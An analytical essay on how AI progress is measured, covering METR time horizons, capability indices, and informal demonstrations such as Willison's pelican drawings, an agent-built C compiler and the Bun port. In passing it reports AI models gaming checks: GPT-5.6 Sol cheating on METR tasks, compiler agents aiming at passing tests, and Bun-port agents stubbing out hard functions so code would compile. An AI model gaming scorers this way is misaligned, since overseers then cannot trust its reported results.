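The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those values imply a b of about 0.58, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only 1.5. A headline saying that a model "can do five-hour tasks" therefore describes tasks it fails half the time, and someone who needs 80% success has to keep to much shorter ones.

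To get a rate, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a line to the logarithms. The version it published in January 2026, called Time Horizon 1.1, gave these results:

| Start of the period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

All three rows come from the same data, and the doubling time more than halves when the starting year moves from 2019 to 2024. This is good evidence that growth sped up at some point, because it draws on many models rather than two, but it is weaker evidence of how fast the horizon is growing now. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about 10× a year, compared with about 3× before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizable share of the computing power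 that companies use.

Anthropic says that the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. It gives three examples from its own models: four minutes in March 2024, about an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Taken alone, these give a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second, which would be a slowdown. Three points are too few to show reliably whether the doubling rate is rising or falling.

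METR's estimates also change with its method. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical model, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. That fits the two figures cited for Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours and about 12 hours. The correction matters for claims about a single model but hardly affects the trend. At one doubling every 89 days, two years contain about eight doublings. Lowering the final estimate by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 93 days.

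A more serious problem is that too few tasks are hard enough to measure the newest models. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers values above that unreliable. New tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. Lee notes that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single human result on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would have to find an experienced programmer who was free for a month.

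Scoring can matter even more than the length of the tasks. In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. The horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and more than 270 hours under the most lenient. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which would be a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If the question is whether the model did the work, an attempt that games the scorer is a failure, so 11.3 hours seems the most useful estimate. It could still understate what Sol would achieve if cheating were impossible.

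### A common index and the cost of a fixed score

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids the need for human timings by combining many existing tests. It gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty and a steepness, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch estimates all these numbers together, choosing the ones that best reproduce the published scores. The index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link their tests. When an old test saturates, harder ones can still distinguish between models, so the index has no maximum. But its points are arbitrary units, so Lewis's question about what a point is worth applies here too.

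Epoch estimates a rate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The technology writer Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the two rates correspond to doublings every 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to the four months that Anthropic gives for METR's chart. The rule itself comes from METR's results, which makes this agreement weaker as confirmation.

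Anthropic keeps a similar index, and the acceleration estimated from it depends heavily on where the analyst splits the trend. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic first split the trend at Opus 4.5, and the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. When it split the trend at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3, but the steeper slope then depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview had been nearly six points above it. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the slope because it did not advance the frontier. This follows the usual convention, but including Opus 4.7 would have made the jump look more like an exception.

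METR examined the question with access to Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, and the difference comes from models that the company had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that a single jump at Mythos Preview could still explain the results from the public models alone, but that the results from the internal models rule this out.

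METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were a fifth higher than the one METR used, the factor would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. Readers must also take much of the report on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with the leaders.

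Different measures can also give completely different histories. OpenAI has published its models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it receives any further training. On this measure, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and a large improvement followed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes. Over the period in which perplexity barely moved, METR's time horizon grew from four minutes to about six hours, or 6.5 doublings. The likely explanation is that most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture. (OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on, so the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact.)

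Another way to measure progress is to hold the score fixed and track its cost. One Useful Thing reports that the cost of one correct answer on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a factor of 750. If the fall took place over the 30 months that the post covers, the cost halved about every three months. This measure remains useful after a test has saturated, and it matters to anyone paying for the work. But it combines the effects of better models, cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. It also needs a minimum accuracy, because each GPQA question has four options and random guessing produces correct answers at almost no cost.

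### Whether these rates carry over to ordinary work

Most of these measures come from tasks that a program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of how its tasks differ from real work: they are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom penalise mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace workers, and also criticises METR for timing a small, unrepresentative group of people. That conclusion goes too far, since the tasks include software work that takes skilled people hours. But the horizon clearly depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives the example of simple computer chores that took people about two minutes. The best systems completed a little over 40% of them, when their horizon on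 METR's tasks was about an hour.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how the company's agents do in its researchers' daily work. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a human would need and used an AI agent to judge whether each had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention, so the success rates don't show what the agents could do alone. They also exclude sessions with an uncertain outcome, so they are too high if those sessions failed more often than the rest.

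The follow-up to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, reports that the share of tasks agents finished without help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The rate for building research infrastructure was 43%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes. These are therefore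 not fixed-task comparisons, although they cover work that people needed done.

Naam uses these figures, and a similar chart from Google, to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates derived from Epoch's index and METR's chart are roughly six hours (41 times the Google figure) and nine hours (33 times the OpenAI figure). The original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, was too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

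Part of the gap comes from how each side measures time. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the code, and Naam accepts that a specialist may need as little as a tenth of that time. The full tenfold difference would shrink the gap with OpenAI's data from 33× to 3.3×, and a smaller difference would shrink it less. A 3.3× gap is less than two doublings, or about seven months at METR's recent pace.

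His claim about growth is harder to explain away, but it depends on the choice of 80%. A rough check is to fit METR's formula to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their typical lengths:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

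The exact values deserve little trust, since two groups are barely enough to draw a curve and the 80% figures extend it to tasks much shorter than those in either group. The pattern still makes sense, because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. This flattened the curve, which raises the 50% point much more than the 80% point. Naam's slower rate is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, but someone asking whether agents are getting better at long tasks would find growth not far behind that in METR's chart.

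The AI 2027 forecasters and METR had already conceded some of this. Naam credits the forecasters with expecting a significant gap between benchmark times and real ones, and they have since revised their forecasts. METR's newest results also support part of his case. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks than the old suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work requires judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

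## What an informal demonstration can and cannot show

People usually see an *informal demonstration* of a model rather than a comparison with counted runs and matched budgets. An informal demonstration is an example of a model doing a task, published without a protocol fixed in advance or a count of all the tries. It may be a drawing, a short game, or a compiler that took two weeks to write. Such examples can be good evidence, but usually for a narrower claim than people draw from them.

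### One success, one failure

A genuine success proves that the model can do the task with the harness, budget and human help it had. Nobody has to repeat it for that to be true, and other people's failures cannot cancel it. (It does have to be genuine, so the model must have done the work and not copied an answer or fooled the check.)

A failure proves less than a success, because the claim that a model *cannot* do something covers every prompt, harness and budget anyone might have tried. In November 2026 Willison asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a pelican on a bicycle at each of its five effort levels. At the highest level, the model used 128,000 tokens thinking and returned no picture, but it drew the best pelican of the set one level down. A tester who tried only the highest level would have reported that a leading model couldn't draw a pelican. A failure is more convincing when someone who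 wanted the model to succeed has tried several workarounds.

Even a genuine success in a single run is compatible with a true success rate of only 5%, and if the number of runs is unknown, it is compatible with any rate above zero. A success also doesn't show that earlier models would have failed, because testers may not have given them the same tools and patience. And it doesn't show what caused the result when several things changed at once, as in Project Fetch, where the later run had a newer model and far fewer people.

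### Which results get published

People share results that impress or amuse them and rarely mention the dull ones. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 500 tries. If 100 people each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. If 1,000 people try, it is 86%. A new model that attracts ten times as many users could therefore produce an impressive video that its predecessor never did, even if it is no better at the task.

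People also select striking failures to share. A critic who spends an hour looking for mistakes will usually find some, and readers see those mistakes without the correct answers. Selection is harder to notice with large projects, because someone who spends weeks on a project that fails has little reason to write about it.

The obvious remedy is to run the same prompt on every new model and publish whatever it produces. Two of the best-known informal tests come fairly close to this.

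### The pelican and the otter

Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, gave 16 models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a text format that describes a picture as shapes and coordinates, so a model that produces only text can draw in it. He chose the subject partly because he likes pelicans and partly because he was fairly sure no such files existed for models to have trained on. He still uses the prompt, and by late November 2026 his blog had 163 posts tagged with it.

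Willison's demonstration has the strengths of a constant prompt and a series of more than two years. Anyone can also spot errors in the drawings, such as a bicycle frame that wouldn't steer, bird legs on the wrong sides or a wing that doesn't reach the handlebars. Because Willison publishes the drawings, a new judge could still score old and new ones together without knowing which model made each.

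One weakness is that each model normally makes only one drawing per setting. Glaser's repeated drawings showed how much a picture can depend on its first composition, so one drawing doesn't show how the next would look. The effort setting also affects the result. When Willison raised the effort of Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Google's cheapest Gemini 4 model, from high to extra high, its output grew from 5,311 tokens to 31,477 and the cost rose from 4 cents to nearly 24. The extra-high pelican was competitive with those of Gemini 4 Neon, which costs twice as much per token. A reader who saw one pelican from each model could easily mistake a difference in effort for a difference between the models.

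The result of an informal demonstration also depends partly on the judge's taste. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus* (Willison, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 with a small, 21-gigabyte Alibaba model running on a laptop. The small model drew a correct bicycle frame and Opus did not, even on a second try at maximum effort. Willison suspected that Alibaba might have trained for the test, so he used a backup prompt he had kept secret, a flamingo on a unicycle. The small model won again, partly because it had labelled the bird's sunglasses in a code comment. A different judge might reasonably have ignored the comment, or marked the sunglasses down because the prompt didn't ask for them.

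Willison very much doubted that the small model was more useful than Opus 4.7. Until then, he wrote, better pelicans had mostly come from more useful models. But the pelicans and the models' usefulness had both been improving for eighteen months, so they would correlate even if pelican quality were not a measure of usefulness. Comparing two models released on the same day is a better test, and in this case the connection did not hold. Drawing in SVG is a narrow skill, so a better pelican from a newer model is evidence of little more than improved SVG drawing.

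By late 2026 the pelican prompt also left little room to measure further improvement. Willison found that Gemini models had all drawn great pelicans for some time, so he added a much harder request for a 3D animation in which Yonkers, a city next to New York, stands up as a giant robot and stomps around the boroughs. He ran the GPT models in OpenAI's coding tool and Gemini 4 Carbon in Google's, and Gemini needed a further prompt before it produced a standalone file. The new test leaves models plenty of room to improve, but it compares them together with their coding tools, so it isolates the models less well than the old test did.

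The otter series has a similar history. Ethan Mollick, who writes One Useful Thing, was on a flight with his daughter when he asked an image generator for an "otter on a plane using wifi". He has since repeated the prompt with many tools. Midjourney's results went from a mass of melted fur at the start of 2022 to an otter with too many fingers at the end of that year. By 2023 the otter looked photographic but had a strange keyboard, and by 2025 the whole picture was convincing.

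Mollick shows the best of the first four images each time and says so. Because the rule stays the same, it distorts the comparison much less than an undisclosed choice would. It probably still favors the earlier versions, because picking the best of four helps most when the images vary widely in quality, and Mollick writes that the latest image generators depend less on luck. The published images may therefore understate the progress.

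Only the Midjourney pictures form a series from one company. For video, Mollick compared a tool from Runway in July 2024 with Google's Veo 3 a year later. This comparison shows what the best available product could do at each date, but not how much either company's model improved. He also asked language models to draw the otter in TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams. GPT-4 did badly. The much later Gemini 2.5 Pro drew a recognisable otter but placed it on the wing, which is a fair reading of "on a plane". Ambiguous wording like this can make a model look worse than it is.

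### Did companies train on the pelican?

Because the prompt is famous, companies could contaminate the test by training their models on this exact drawing. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) replied that they would get caught, because he would test any suspiciously good model on other animals and vehicles. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, has denied that the company trains for SVG art.

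In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) carried out that check systematically. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts and ran each prompt three times on seven models from different companies, producing 1,008 images for about $80. An AI judge rated the animal, the vehicle and the action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

The raw scores gave no sign of special training. Pelicans came sixth among the eight animals, bicycles fifth among the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd among the 48 combinations. But these drawings may simply be hard, and a company could train on them and still draw better cats. Castillo therefore fitted a statistical model that allows for difficulty:

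score = company's general level + difficulty of this combination + company's extra on pelicans + company's extra on bicycles + company's extra on the exact pair + noise

A company that had trained on the famous prompt should show a positive bonus in at least one of the last three places. Only one of the 21 estimates across seven companies differed significantly from zero, a bonus of 0.27 points for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 21. The largest bonus on the exact pair, 0.35 points for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was also within the range of chance.

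Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, but 20 of 21 antelopes on scooters did too. The shared direction is therefore weak evidence that the pelican picture was memorised. Animals and bicycles are both easier to draw from the side.

This is reasonable evidence against crude cheating, but the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The confidence intervals averaged about ±0.6 points on a 1-to-5 scale, so a company could have gained half a point from training without being detected. The method also measures each company against the average of the seven. If all of them had trained on the pelican equally, that combination would simply seem easier, and the only evidence against this would be the poor raw ranking. Castillo used a single model as the judge and did not check its consistency.

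Castillo acknowledges that this design cannot detect training on SVG drawings in general, because such training would raise all 48 scores alike. Castillo also writes that Google openly works on SVG drawing as a whole. The resulting improvement is real for a buyer who needs SVG drawings, and it is misleading only when someone treats the pelican drawing as a sign of general ability.

Castillo compared companies at one date, so his study doesn't show whether pelicans have improved faster than other drawings from one version to the next. Running all 48 prompts on an older model would allow a direct comparison of the gains, and would cost roughly $11 at the same average price.

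### A C compiler written by a team of agents

Large software projects seem to offer stronger evidence, because nobody produces a working compiler by luck. In February 2026, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, described how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. Carlini wanted it to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

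The harness started 16 agents, each in an isolated workspace, and gave each a new session whenever it finished one. An agent claimed a job by writing a small text file, so that two agents would not work on the same thing. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced about 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000, and wrote a compiler with 100,000 lines of code. According to Carlini, the compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families, compile the video game Doom, and pass 99% of most compiler test suites.

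Carlini did not write the compiler's code, but he put most of his effort into the tests and feedback. He watched for Claude's mistakes and designed tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that stopped this. He also assigned some agents to particular jobs, such as removing duplicate code.

His most important intervention came when the agents tried to compile the kernel. They had been able to divide the hundreds of separate failures in the test suites among themselves, but the kernel was one giant task, so all 16 hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, the standard free C compiler, and only a random selection with Claude's. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files. This let each agent look for a different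 fault. Without this human contribution, running 16 agents instead of one would have helped very little at that stage.

The project is relevant to measuring progress because Carlini has used it as a benchmark across the whole Claude 4 series. In two sentences, he reports that the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a functional compiler and that Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, though that compiler could not compile any real large project. He gives no session counts, costs or descriptions of the harness for those models, and doesn't say whether they had the GCC test.

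The order of the models is believable, since one person pursued the same goal with all of them and could easily tell the results apart. It is much less clear how much of the improvement came from the model. Much of Carlini's article explains what he learned about building harnesses for teams of agents, so the earlier models may well have had a worse harness. If a single new test could get 16 stuck agents working again, it might have helped Opus 4.5 as well.

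### What outsiders found in the compiler

Anthropic published the source code and its full history, so other people could test the claims. A few days after the release, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reported a trial on the same version of Linux. The compiler processed all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but the build then failed with 40,784 errors at the linking stage, which joins the compiled files into one program.

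This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini. He had said that the compiler's own assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of compilation, were still somewhat buggy, and that the demonstration video used GCC's instead. The blogger seems to have let the new compiler do more of that work. Whether it could compile the Linux kernel depended on which tools were used. Some users could not even compile the example in the project's instructions, because the compiler failed to find standard files on their machines.

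The blogger also compiled SQLite, a widely used database program. The compiled database gave correct answers, but a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds on a version compiled by GCC without optimisation took over two hours on this one, 737 times as long. One of the 42 queries took 7,432 seconds, about 98% of the total, and without it the new version was only about ten times as slow. The blogger attributes this to a nested loop of roughly a billion steps. But the GCC version answered the same query in 0.047 seconds, far too fast for a billion steps, so the two versions probably reached the answer by different routes.

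Lattner (2026), who created the major compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* and considers it a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might build. He found signs that the agents had aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the general problem, and he expects the compiler to do poorly on code outside its test suite. He also recognised many ideas from LLVM and GCC, whose code he takes to be in Claude's training data, so the agents may have remembered existing compilers well even though they had no internet access.

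With this much help, a model of early 2026 could produce a large, mostly correct compiler, which few people would have predicted a year before. Neither review changes that, but both show the limits of the claim. A test suite that guides the work cannot also measure the result independently, so a later comparison between model versions should include programs that the agents never saw.

### The Bun port

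*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an even larger demonstration five months later. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. He created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and he estimates that a small team would have needed a year. The main job took 11 days in May, with up to 64 copies of Claude working on it. It would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, according to Willison (2026).

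The port is stronger evidence of a working result than the compiler. Bun already had a test suite with a million checks, written in a language that did not depend on Zig or Rust, so nobody had to devise a standard to suit the AI. The port passed the suite on all six combinations of operating system and processor. It has also been in use since June as part of Claude Code, where users noticed little except a slightly faster start on Linux.

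Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before it wrote any code, and for most of the 11 days he monitored the work and had Claude revise the instructions. One early attempt went wrong within two minutes because the agents undid one another's changes. Later, when he asked for every part to compile, the agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He edited the instructions each time, and the final process reflects what he learned.

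The port is weaker evidence of progress between models than the compiler, though, because Sumner reports no run by an earlier model. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 only weeks before he started, and it might have managed a large part of the work under the same instructions. Comparing the compiler with the port is also a poor way to measure progress from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, because the port used about five times as many output tokens and its agents had a complete working program to translate, whereas the compiler's agents had to start from nothing.

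### A bet with written terms

An informal demonstration is much more useful when someone writes down beforehand what will count as success. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that image models would learn to combine the parts of a scene correctly within three years. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the terms. A model could make ten images for each of five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. For at least three of the prompts, at least one image had to be correct in every detail. If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

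In September 2022 Alexander said he had won his bet. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reports that he gave Google's Imagen three out of five. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a hat.

Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate the output of AI models, asked ten of its raters to judge the images. They agreed only that the cat in a top hat clearly passed, and they split evenly on whether the llama had a bell on its tail. Surge also showed the images to people who had not seen the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral, or lipstick on the fox. Someone who knows the prompt tends to find what it describes, and hiding the prompt is a cheap way to remove that expectation. Alexander withdrew his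 claim.

| Images from | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen (same images) | 1 of 5 | Surge's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge's raters |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

Without written terms, people would probably have recorded the Imagen result as a three-month breakthrough. They would also have misdated it, because Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, before the bet existed, and Alexander did not get someone there to run his prompts until September.

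The limit of ten images was also useful. With PARTI, another Google model, Alexander counted two successes and noted that a third prompt came out right in the eleventh image, so by his own scoring one more try would have turned a loss into a win.

Forecasters also overestimated how well models would do under the written terms. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen of Surge by the end of 2023. Chen then reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024) that DALL-E 3 had passed only two prompts and Midjourney had failed on all 50 images.

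DALL-E 3's result shows a weakness in the terms, which in effect count a prompt as passed if at least one of ten images is correct (pass@10). DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine images out of ten and the farmer in only two, but passed both prompts. A model that draws a scene correctly 20% of the time has an 89% chance of passing under this rule. In June 2025, ChatGPT 4o got all five prompts right on the first try, which is a larger improvement than the increase from two passes to five suggests.

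Scoring still depended on judgment late in the bet. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, written about six months before the deadline, claimed four passes from four images per prompt. That was fewer images than the terms allowed, which could only make success harder. But when Alexander later scored what seem to be the same pictures, he gave them three passes. Even in the final set, Gwern had to decide that the basketball was red enough given the picture's yellow tint.

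In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered this skill. The five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. He tried a new prompt describing a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other figures on a stage, and the same model failed four times in a row.

He is right that five old prompts cannot establish a general skill. But in his own tests, the model correctly drew another new scene, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which is evidence that it had learned more than the bet's prompts. The prompt that failed was harder than any of the five, and he had gone looking for failures. Four failures in four tries are also compatible with a success rate as high as 53%.

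In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander replied that his original post had already dealt with these objections. The post did include a more complicated prompt that ChatGPT 4o got wrong. The two men therefore agree on most of the facts but dispute whether success on the five prompts counts as "mastery", which the terms of the bet never defined. A better version of the bet would have added twenty similar prompts that stayed secret until the deadline. Alexander could have published a checksum of the list in 2022 to prove that he hadn't changed it.

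### Questions to ask about a demonstration

The following questions work for a drawing as well as for a large project. They are in order of importance, because the later ones hardly matter if the result isn't real. The right-hand column applies them to the C compiler.

| Question | The C compiler |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the result work, and who besides its maker has checked? | Mostly. Outsiders confirmed that it compiles real programs, but one could not link the kernel. |
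| 2. Which model, harness and budget produced it? | Opus 4.6, 16 agents, nearly 2,000 sessions, just under $20,000. |
| 3. What did people add along the way? | New tests, the comparison with GCC, and special jobs for some agents. |
| 4. How many tries were there, and what happened to the others? | Carlini describes one project with Opus 4.6 and mentions no others. |
| 5. Who decided what would count as success, and when? | Carlini set the goal at the start, but added tests as the work went on. |
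| 6. Could the model have seen a solution? | Probably. Lattner takes GCC and LLVM to be in its training data. |
| 7. Did an earlier model get the same chance? | Earlier models had the same goal, but Carlini doesn't give their budget or harness. |

The answers support the claim that Opus 4.6 could write a working but inefficient C compiler with a lot of expert help, and they make it likely that Opus 4.5 was worse at this. They don't show how much worse it was, or that the model alone made the difference.

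The seventh answer is the weakest, and a fairly cheap experiment could improve it. Repeating the whole project with Opus 4.5 would cost around $20,000, but the experiment could cover only the much shorter part where the two models seem to differ. Carlini says Opus 4.5 could pass the test suites but then failed on real projects. The published history should contain the point at which Opus 4.6 had reached 99% on the tests and its agents moved on to five small programs, including SQLite and the programming language Lua. Opus 4.5 could start from there.

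If Anthropic still offers both models, a tester could start each from that version of the code, with the final set of tests and no human help, and count how many of the five programs it gets to compile and run correctly. A session cost about $10 on average, so 50 sessions for each model would cost roughly $1,000 in total. Opus 4.6 would have the advantage of working on its own code, and one run of each model would detect only a large difference, but Carlini describes a large difference. If Opus 4.5 also gets most of the programs to work, much of the success that readers have credited to the newer model is due to the harness.
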